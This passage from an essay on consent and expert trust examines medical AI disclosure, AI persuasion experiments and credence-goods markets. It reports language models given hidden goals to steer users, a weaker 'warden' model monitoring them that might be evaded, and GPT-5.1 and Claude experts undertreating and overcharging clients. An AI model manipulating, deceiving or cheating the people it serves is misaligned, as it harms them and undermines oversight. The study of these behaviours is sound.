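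In practice, the two accounts may often lead to the same decision. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the duty to help people decide well would be a strong reason not to give a dangerous infusion that the patient cannot assess. But that duty is less strict than the duty to obtain valid consent, so a hospital might let other considerations outweigh it. On Dougherty's account, the patient's agreement cannot justify the infusion at all.

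For AI, Dougherty's account looks like the safer guide. An honest asker's duty to explain ends when no explanation works, so if honesty is enough, a system does not become harder to consent to as its risks become harder to understand. But Dougherty's account also has a serious problem. The medic understands spinal injuries and can judge what is best for the refugee. A hospital that can't understand the AI's forecast would have to ask the AI what is best for the patient, and nobody could check the answer.

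### Whose knowledge counts

In both of Millum and Bromwich's cases, the person who asks for consent is also the one who knows whatever is known about the risks. An AI can separate these roles. Suppose a hospital's AI finds that patients with a rare blood marker often bleed after a certain procedure, and records this in a log that nobody reads. A doctor then asks a patient with the marker for consent and tells him every risk she knows. It isn't obvious whether this is more like the case where nobody knows the risk or the case where the researcher withholds it.

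Millum and Bromwich argue that what a person asking for consent must disclose depends on what she knows, because she can't control someone's decision by withholding a fact she doesn't have. In their view, a researcher who carelessly misses a serious risk reported in several leading journals has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field, but the consent she obtains is still valid. By the same reasoning, the consent the doctor obtains without reading the log is also valid.

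Dougherty's test supports the opposite conclusion, because it covers whatever the asker can reasonably be expected to know. A hospital that uses an AI to find such patterns can reasonably be expected to read the AI's warnings. If the patient would have refused had he heard about the bleeding, his consent is invalid. Dougherty also allows that an institution may have a duty to disclose, as well as the person who works for it, which makes it harder for the hospital to use the doctor's ignorance as an excuse.

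These are extensions of both accounts, and neither account settles what it takes for a hospital to know something. One reason to count the log as the hospital's knowledge is that the opposite rule would reward hospitals for not reading it. The AI also differs from the acquaintance with the unpublished study, because the hospital chose it, runs it and can question it. Someone preparing a consent conversation could ask the AI which risks to this patient are missing from the form. If a pattern exists only in the AI's internal calculations and no one could have retrieved it by asking, it is closer to a risk that nobody knows about.

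The case is simpler if the AI itself talks to the patient. If it has recorded a risk and doesn't mention it, the patient decides based on facts the AI has selected, and it matters little to the patient whether a machine can really know anything.

However, if the AI's records count as the hospital's knowledge, the hospital may have to tell patients more than they can take in, because the disclosure condition requires more of an asker who knows more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that listing every very serious risk can already make consent forms too long to understand, and an AI might find hundreds more. Millum and Bromwich suggest starting with the facts that one would expect to matter and then asking whether the person wants to hear more. This works only if whoever picks those first facts can tell which of the AI's findings matter.

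### Consent to medical AI

A patient who consents to medical AI may be agreeing to a treatment that an AI recommended, to the AI's part in the decision, or to the use of her data, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. The review cites legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany that suggest existing consent law can handle AI through familiar questions, such as whether a risk is important or a use is experimental.

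Recent laws mostly require disclosure that AI is in use. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires that patients be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The duty does not cover a program that reads scans in the background, because patients do not deal with it directly, but Italy requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care.

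The U.S. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and the states have been writing their own. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell their patients and review the records it generates, as the Texas Academy of Family Physicians explains in *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. Except in emergencies, practitioners must tell patients by the day treatment begins. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have laws on AI in mental or behavioral health services, according to the American Medical Association.

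*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) reports that, in practice, patients rarely learn when an AI has contributed materially to a finding, though several American health systems now mention AI in their consent forms for scans. Some patients have no doctor who could tell them. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and can work without a trained person to read the images. They write that patients do not learn that an AI has analyzed their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. In an early study in Tanzania, the software gave a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 84 percent of the time. That may be far better than no screening, but the software will miss some sick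 people, who may go home untreated and infect others.

Brown and Yamoah rely on published studies and guides to using the software. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems, so it is uncertain how many know that software is reading their X-rays. They argue for telling patients whatever the number, because they object to leaving it to chance whether a patient finds out.

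Patients disagree about how much they want to be told about the use of AI in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 28 of 42 people surveyed thought it important to learn about every use. In focus groups, some cared only about consequential uses such as diagnosis, not about scheduling. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to know whether an AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

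These samples are small, but they bear on Millum and Bromwich's question of what a person would reasonably expect to hear. Saying nothing about the AI misleads patients who assume that a radiologist has read their scan, but it may be harmless if they regard the AI as one more instrument. Expectations will probably change as AI becomes more common, and a duty to disclose that depends on them could then shrink without the systems becoming any safer.

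A notice that AI was involved also does little to help someone decide. A patient who receives one still doesn't know how often the system is wrong about people like her, whether a doctor checked the result, or what would happen if she declined. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends disclosing the system's important limitations, the possibility of error and the alternatives whenever AI meaningfully affects a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. These disclosures are closer to the information that Dougherty's refugee lacked.

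In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians worried that broader disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. That comparison works for an AI whose role is as limited as a suture's, but not for one that determines whether to operate at all.

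### When understanding fails

A patient who can't understand the details of her treatment might consent to a way of deciding them. She could agree that an AI will set her dose each day within a stated range, that a nurse will stop it if her blood pressure falls below a certain level, and that she can end the arrangement whenever she likes. She needs to know how dangerous the whole arrangement is, but not how the AI chooses each dose. Doctors may be able to tell her the danger from the results of earlier patients.

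Some of Dougherty's examples suggest that people can consent to something before they know exactly what it will be. A patient can agree to "either a biopsy or a camera" without knowing which. Someone can even agree to a surprise, though this doesn't include agreeing to a punch. One explanation is that she consents only to the kinds of surprise she implicitly has in mind. This matters with AI because a very capable system may do things that no patient would have thought to rule out. Writing the limits down would be safer than relying on what both sides supposedly meant. If the AI invents a kind of treatment nobody has imagined, it is unclear whether anyone can consent to it in advance. Dougherty finds the argument about consent to wholly new experiences finely balanced, but leans toward saying that people can't give it.

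The patient could also waive her right to an explanation. Many people would rather leave some medical decisions to a doctor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds waivers easier to accept if the patient can revoke them at any time. It adds that some rights may be impossible to waive, perhaps including the right to withdraw consent to an intrusion in one's body. But a waiver normally means declining an available explanation. If no one can explain the risk, she has no explanation to decline, and signing a waiver would not give her the rough idea of the danger that Dougherty requires.

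Other philosophers are more permissive. According to the encyclopedia, Keren and Lev argue that a patient who understands poorly can still consent validly if she knows this and withholds judgment accordingly. Villiger, and Kious and colleagues, think her consent is valid if she knows this and still prefers the treatment. These views seem to allow a patient to accept even the infusion with the inexplicable risk, if she knows how little she understands. They would not cover a patient who has misunderstood the risk but feels sure that she hasn't. Someone taking consent could test for this by asking the patient what she thinks she does not know.

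The last option is a proxy who decides on the patient's behalf. Hospitals already use proxies for patients who cannot make decisions, and this works because a daughter can usually understand what her unconscious father can't. But if no layperson can follow the AI, she would understand no more than he would if he were awake. A useful proxy would have to understand more than the patient does, as a specialist or a panel of independent reviewers might. If no human understands enough, the only candidate left may be another AI.

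A competent patient would have to appoint such a proxy herself, which is also an act of consent. She would need to know what it may decide, whose interests it serves, how often it has been wrong and how to dismiss it. She may be able to understand this even if she cannot understand the treatment. But an AI proxy could make mistakes that she has no way of noticing, and being able to dismiss it helps little if she never learns that she should. She can also appoint it only for herself, so her choice cannot replace the consent of a whole public.

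## Checking that agreement was not produced by persuasion

A patient can understand every relevant fact and still agree only because someone steered her into it. Consent must therefore also be voluntary. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies this condition to dealings between people and software agents. Nobody may coerce the person consenting, and the party asking may not dominate or mislead her. He criticizes the consent that websites collect, because people cannot negotiate the terms or work out where their data will go, so they accept whatever the site offers.

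Threats are fairly easy to recognize. It is harder to judge an AI system that threatens nobody, makes few false claims and still gets the answer its owner wants.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as openly trying to influence someone by giving them relevant facts and sound reasons, which they can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias. A common view in medical ethics is that manipulation makes consent invalid, but there is much less agreement about which influences count as manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). One of its examples is a surgeon who knows that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 percent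 survive it than when they hear the equally true statement that 10 percent die. She uses the first wording because she thinks the operation is best for them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in an influential account, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This covers the surgeon's wording but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Trickery accounts hold that a manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention. On these accounts, the surgeon manipulates her patients if her wording leaves them less afraid than the risk warrants. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential view but argues that it fails. Other philosophers point to pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that the doctor will be upset by a refusal. Noggle tries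 to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both get people to make mistakes, while Cohen doubts that there is a sharp line to find.

### When the stronger party can produce the sign

Even with an agreed definition, the stronger party can still produce any sign of the weaker party's agreement, which is the problem *Consent across power differentials* describes. The essay counts intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power, partly because they help one party predict how the other will react.

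Suppose there are ten accurate ways to present an operation. One patient would say yes after nine of them, and another, who is much less sure, would say yes after three. If a doctor picks a presentation at random, the first patient is three times as likely to agree, so a yes is evidence of a firm preference. A system that can predict which presentations will work on each patient gets a yes from both every time, so a yes is no longer evidence of a firm preference. Further checks may not help, because a system that can get a patient to say yes might also be able to get them to pass a comprehension quiz and sincerely say they felt no pressure.

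An AI system can develop persuasive tactics without planning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a screen and keeps whichever gets the most people to buy or vote as its owner wants. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates nobody, because it intends nothing. Klenk thinks an influence is manipulative if it operates without regard for whether it shows people real reasons. His view seems more useful for judging consent, since the person asked to consent is in the same position whether the tactic was planned or found by trial and error.

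*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how warmth, the order of topics and gentle repetition can make a choice feel like the user's own, and concludes that outward consent is not evidence of autonomy. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary dealings between people, because the person asking can't predict very much about how the other will respond. Whether it holds for AI depends on how well AI systems can influence people.

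### How far AI systems change minds

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The average setup moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people about 16 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals.

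The more persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, 30 percent of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the greater persuasiveness, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model instructed to produce more facts runs out of true ones and begins to include false ones.

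*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Some of the human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead, in points |
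|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then had eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, were still 4.1 points behind it. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead disappeared. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and 12 under these limits. Listeners were bad at spotting the false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

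AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think. Talking with an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while talking with professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. People using a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4 percent of the time. The figure was 61.2 percent for people using a chatbot instructed to promote those books, and fewer than one in four of these chatbot users noticed any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered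 the figure only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) cut belief change by about half in two experiments with 3,208 Americans by briefly warning them that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. Telling people how a chatbot argues may help more than telling them which products are sponsored.

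All these people were given a persuasive conversation as part of a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the argument, and the rest mostly got brief mentions.

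This is reassuring about elections but less so about consent. A consent conversation has a single topic, and the person must pay attention and answer at the end, so it is more like the one open conversation than the eight weeks of asides. But people may hold firmer views about their own bodies than about a policy they have rarely considered. Akbulut and colleagues came a little closer to testing decisions about the body in part of their study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, which asked participants to choose between two invented food supplements. The AI got people to switch supplements more often than a set of information cards did, but only when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

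### A second model as private adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 120 people. Each discussed four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which business plan to present, which fund to buy and which files to open to a coding agent. In two of the four, picked at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could advise them privately but not block anything. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden helped least with hiring, where the drop of 19 percentage points could be due to chance.

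It also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it increased some people's fear of the worst outcome and made advice to maximize expected returns seem suspicious. Losing some of this agreement did little harm, though, because people who denied an honest coding agent a whole folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

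Per 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35 bad decisions if the advisers are hostile and spoils about 9 good ones if they are honest. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden is worth having when more than about one adviser in five is hostile. If a bad decision is ten times as harmful as a missed good one, one hostile adviser in 40 is enough.

The warden was a weaker model than the adviser it watched. In simulations with AI models in the user's place, advisers with hidden goals succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the adviser. This is encouraging because it suggests that detecting manipulation takes less ability than manipulating someone. But the advisers had no training against the warden, and such training might teach them to evade it. The warden can also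 steer people itself, and participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, so a hospital that profits from consent should not choose the warden.

### Testing an agreement

A warden comments on how an adviser argues. A more direct test is to have an equally able system make the best case for refusing, then see whether the person still agrees. A leaflet of objections is not enough, because conversations with AI in the 2025 study were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages. Both sides should have the same number of words, because much of the AI's advantage over the debaters came from saying more.

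An organization that asks many people for consent can also test its procedure by randomly choosing which side speaks last. If 80 percent agree when the case for the treatment comes last and 78 percent agree when the case against it comes last, the order hardly matters. If the figures are 80 and 35, nearly half of these people's answers depend on who speaks last. Hearing from an opponent is less useful when the person can't tell which of two able arguers is right, a difficulty that judges in debates between AI systems also face.

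Another test is whether the person still agrees after a delay. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Little of the effect may therefore fade overnight, and few patients can wait a year for an operation. If the system keeps talking to the patient during the delay, the delay is an even weaker test.

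An agreement that lasts may still have been produced by manipulation. Between 30 and 39 percent of the readers in the e-book experiment kept their book rather than take a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had pushed those books. But the readers could not pick a different book, so this doesn't show that they would have made the same choice again. People also forget good reasons, so an agreement that fades was not necessarily a bad one. *Consent across power differentials* suggests treating consent as ongoing, so that people can change their minds and notice what they could not have foreseen. This works better for a decision that can be reversed, such as taking a daily drug, than for one that can't, such as an amputation.

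One should also ask who chose the options and their wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist knows he is pretending, but hospital rules force her to admit him. He has limited her options without deceiving her. An AI that drafts a treatment plan could do much the same to a patient by leaving out the option the patient would have preferred and describing the rest honestly.

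Someone with no stake in the patient's decision should ask the system which options it considered and dropped, then settle the list of options, including refusal and waiting. The patient should hear the risk both as a survival rate and as a death rate. If her answer changes with the wording, she has not made up her mind yet.

Searching the transcript for manipulative language is a poor substitute for these tests. When Akbulut and colleagues told their AI to use tactics such as fear and guilt in conversations about public policy, 30 percent of its replies contained such a tactic. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 9 percent did. The two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds.

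### Human experts persuade people too

These tests may seem to hold AI to a standard that no human expert meets, since doctors also choose their words and must state one of the two rates first. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away a person's choice, because the manipulator relies on that person to choose. She adds that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Influence by itself doesn't void consent, since a patient who changes her mind after hearing 37 true and relevant facts has been thoroughly advised.

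Influence can be wrong even though some of it is unavoidable. The encyclopedia compares it to passengers bumping into each other in a crowded subway car. They can't avoid doing so, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door still wrongs him.

I think consent depends most on whether the persuasion would have failed if the proposal had been bad.

A good doctor would struggle to make a strong case for a pointless operation, and a colleague could point out the gaps. The experiments give little sign that AI persuasion depends on merit in the same way. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and in the single conversation that Velez and colleagues tested, the chatbot made supporters of a basic income less favorable to it and opponents more favorable. Human debaters can argue either side too, but a patient can usually find another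 doctor of similar ability to answer the first. If an AI can talk patients into or out of an operation, the hospital needs a reason besides their agreement to think the operation is good for them.

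## Relying on an expert whose work you cannot judge

People relied on experts they couldn't check long before AI. Few patients can tell whether a surgeon's advice is right, and few drivers know whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox. They accept this because safeguards such as courts, reputation and competition restrain the expert. Economists have tested how well such safeguards work on human experts, and have begun to repeat the tests with language models.

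### Three ways to cheat a client

A credence good is a service whose buyers cannot judge whether they need it or how good it is, sometimes even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term in 1973. Buyers can inspect clothes before they pay, and they find out what a wine is like by drinking it. But a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

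*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of fraud. A mechanic undertreats if he does too little and the car still doesn't run, overtreats if he replaces parts that were fine, and overcharges if he does the right repair but bills for work he never did. Only undertreatment leaves the driver with a result she can see is bad. An AI agent that writes software could similarly leave a function unfinished, rewrite code that worked, or report tests it never ran.

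Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to undergo one of seven major operations. This may be because surgeons recommend fewer needless operations to patients who can judge the advice, though doctors may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

### What the client can expect

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, use a standard model of such a market with four experts and four clients. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be serious or minor. The client doesn't know which, but the expert can tell. Solving the problem is worth 10 to her, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only minor problems, while an expensive one costs him 6 and solves both kinds. Each expert posts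 a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. The client then either stays out or picks an expert, whose treatment and bill she must accept.

With no rules, an expert earns most by giving every client the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. A client who foresees this cares only about the higher price, *p*. The cheap treatment solves her problem half the time, so her expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − *p*, or 5 − *p*. This beats 1.6 only if *p* is 3 or less. Competition pushes the price down to 3, where the expert still makes a profit of 1 and the client's expected payoff is 2.

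Under liability, the expert must solve the client's problem. He still charges everyone the higher price, *p*, but the client now gets 10 for certain and is left with 10 − *p*. Half the clients need the treatment that costs the expert 6 and half need the one that costs him 2, so treating a client costs him 4 on average. The lowest whole-number price that gives him a profit is 5, which leaves the client with 5. Clients do well even though experts overcharge everyone with a minor problem.

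A client and her expert together gain 3 on average without rules and 6 under liability. The difference comes from serious problems, which are half of all problems. Solving a serious problem creates a net gain of 4, while giving it the cheap treatment wastes 2. Leaving it unsolved therefore makes the two of them worse off by 6, which is an average loss of 3 across all problems.

The model also covers verifiability, where clients can see which treatment they received and pay its price. An expert who posts prices of 3 and 7 earns 1 from either treatment, so he gains nothing by giving the wrong one, and the model assumes that he is then honest. His clients again pay 5 on average and always have their problem solved. If an expert's prices make one treatment more profitable than the other, clients can work out that he will give it to everyone, and they go elsewhere. In theory, being able to see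 what the expert did protects clients as much as a legal duty to solve their problem would.

### What people did with these rules

Dulleck and colleagues tested this prediction on 936 students, who played for real money over 16 rounds. The experiment's 16 conditions covered every combination of four features: whether sellers were liable, whether clients could verify the treatment, whether clients could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and whether clients chose among four sellers or dealt with one assigned by the computer. The numbers were the same as in the model above, except that sellers who didn't trade also received 1.6.

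Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved. The figures come from the conditions in which clients could not recognize sellers.

| Rule | Clients who traded, assigned seller | Efficiency, assigned seller | Efficiency, competing sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 88% |

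Liability made a large difference. Verifiability made almost none unless sellers competed, and even then it left most of the possible gains unrealized. The theory had assumed that sellers would post prices at which they lost no profit by being honest. When clients were assigned a seller, only about 4 percent of price lists met that condition, and about 95 percent rewarded undertreatment. Verifiability protected clients from being billed for treatment they had not received, but they still could not tell which treatment they had needed.

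When clients were assigned a seller and there were no rules, 27 percent of sellers were still honest, giving the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Trusting sellers was nevertheless a poor choice, since clients in that condition earned 1.00 per round on average and would have had 1.6 for staying out. Clients learned this slowly, partly because a client with a minor problem gets a good result even from a seller who cheats. That may also help explain why letting clients recognize sellers did little to improve efficiency.

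The result matters for AI because many proposals to make AI systems transparent resemble verifiability. A complete log of an agent's actions lets a client check that the agent did what it reported, but she lacks the expertise to judge whether those actions were the right ones.

Liability was also stronger in the laboratory than it can be elsewhere, because the software removed the option to undertreat. Outside it, a client has to notice the failure, prove it and find someone who can make the expert pay. Erlei and Meub point out that fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove.

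### Dentists and repair shops

Experiments with working professionals show how common such problems are. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020), a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28 percent recommended treatment. Dentists can honestly disagree about a tooth, so not every such recommendation was fraudulent. But dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free appointments to fill, were more likely to recommend needless work. On ordinary visits, the patient received fewer such recommendations when he appeared to have higher social status. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference.

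On some visits the patient also mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website that gives free advice and was waiting for an answer. The rate of needless recommendations was only slightly lower on those visits, and the difference could be due to chance.

In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent undercover customers to 103 German repair shops with desktop computers whose memory modules had been deliberately damaged, a fault that a competent technician should find in under ten minutes. As a stronger hint, some customers said that another shop had already looked at the machine.

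| What the customer said about another shop | Successful repairs | Average price of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | €189 |
| It had found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| It had found a hardware problem that nobody could repair | 79% | €242 |

The differences in successful repairs could be due to chance, but the highest price was significantly above the lowest. Perhaps the shops assumed that a customer on a second visit would accept any offer, or took the mistaken diagnosis as a sign that she knew little about computers.

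Both studies tested whether experts behave better when they know about another opinion, and the mere existence of a second checker seems to be a weak deterrent. They did not test whether a client who compares two diagnoses chooses better, and Bindra and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which second opinions did increase efficiency.

### Language models as experts and clients

Erlei and Meub had the language model GPT-5.1 play every role in their market. In one-round markets with no rules, the AI clients avoided all experts except those the researchers had told to maximize the joint earnings of expert and client. Under a liability rule, all the clients bought.

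In markets of 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients took part, but the fraud continued. In the human experiment, competing sellers with no rules and no reputations to protect had undertreated 73 percent of clients with serious problems. GPT-5.1 undertreated such clients nearly every time, both when told to maximize its own earnings and when given no goal. When told to care only about fairness between itself and the client, it did so 2 percent of the time. The researchers had asked the model to find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B", so its cheating is weak evidence of how it would treat a real patient. But the results show that an instruction the client never sees can greatly change how often the model cheats.

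The AI clients focused on prices and largely ignored the experts' incentives. In markets with self-interested experts, clients earned less when they could recognize individual experts. Each group of four clients earned 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 when experts were anonymous and the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Recognizing experts raised clients' earnings when the experts had no stated goal. An AI agent may therefore fail to protect a person dealing with an AI expert if the agent can be lured by a low price.

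*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested whether human clients would buy from experts in one-round markets. With no rules, 66 percent bought when the experts were human, and 44 to 50 percent bought when the experts were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, instructed to maximize their earnings. The clients were right to be warier of the AI experts, which always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while only 15 to 20 percent of human experts overcharged. Under liability, about 78 percent of clients bought, whether the experts were human or AI.

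Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When clients could see the goal, 80 percent of them bought even without rules, compared with 66 percent when it was hidden. The share of experts who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 percent, since most clients preferred an AI told to maximize joint earnings. Human experts can't offer this safeguard, because clients can't see their motives. It worked because the experimenters guaranteed that the goal shown to clients was the real one. A real client would need someone to confirm which instructions the system runs on, and the system may also have tendencies from its training that aren't in its instructions.

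### When a layperson may defer

Markets show when clients benefit from trusting experts, and philosophers have asked when it is reasonable for a layperson to believe them. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that an expert does. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to trust than to think for oneself.

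Hardwig assumed that someone in the chain has the evidence. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 is hard to fit into his account, because nobody who vouches for it has read it through. They rely instead on evidence that the checking programs are reliable.

In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: their arguments, their credentials, their track records, the interests that might bias them, and the opinions of other experts. He was cautious about the arguments, since a layperson often can't assess them and may have to go by how well each expert answers the other. How well an AI answers is even weaker evidence, because language models respond fluently whether or not they are right. Test scores and outside audits are rough equivalents of credentials for AI,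 and the interests to ask about are mostly those of the company that built or deployed the system.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far a person should defer to an AI that has proved more reliable than she is. One answer is that the AI's verdict should replace her own reasons entirely. A simple example supports this answer. Suppose an AI is right about 95 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 70 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32 percent of cases, and the AI will be right in 89 percent of those. A doctor who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will be no more accurate than she was without it.

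Lange rejects the view that a user should completely replace her own reasons with an AI's judgment. The AI may lack information that she has, and when it has a good record, she is tempted to assume that it has considered everything. It also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that a human expert gives when a question is beyond his competence. And if it gives no reasons, she gives up her own and gets none in return. Lange proposes that she defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or she has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

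The last exception is the easiest to abuse, because almost anyone who disagrees with an AI can think of something it may have overlooked. It is most useful when the user can name a fact the AI never received. For example, a doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a drug still listed in his file, and she can add this and ask again. A feeling that the diagnosis is wrong is worth much less, given the 89 percent. Lange thinks few current systems warrant this much deference, though narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close. Even when users have good reason to believe a system about its subject, that does not give it authority to make decisions for people.

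### Someone to hold liable

An AI system has no savings or license to lose, so liability has to fall on the company that built it or the hospital that uses it. This could work well, because a hospital that pays for its AI's failures has a reason to test the AI before using it and can test it far better than a patient can. The experiments don't show whether the threat of punishment would restrain an AI directly, because the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible for the AI experts too.

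Liability also requires that someone be able to recognize a failure, which is harder to meet. In the model, the client always finds out whether her problem was solved. If an AI writes a hospital's ten-year plan, nobody, including a court, may ever know whether a better plan was available. Liability might then reward systems whose failures are hard to prove. It also does not deter overtreatment, because overtreatment does solve the client's problem. The threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds everything the liable company owns, so it is weakest against the largest disasters.

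### A record of outcomes

Goldman illustrates a useful track record with the prediction of an eclipse. A layperson who doesn't know how an astronomer calculates the date can still check the prediction by looking at the sky that day. AI systems are easier to check this way than human experts, because a hospital can test a system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes before using it on patients.

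But an expert's record shows only the failures that clients notice. If half of an expert's clients need an expensive treatment that would work for everyone, and the rest need only a cheap one, giving everyone the cheap treatment will visibly fail half of them. Giving everyone the expensive treatment will produce a perfect record, even though half of them didn't need it. Likewise, a dentist who fills healthy teeth will have many patients with no toothache.

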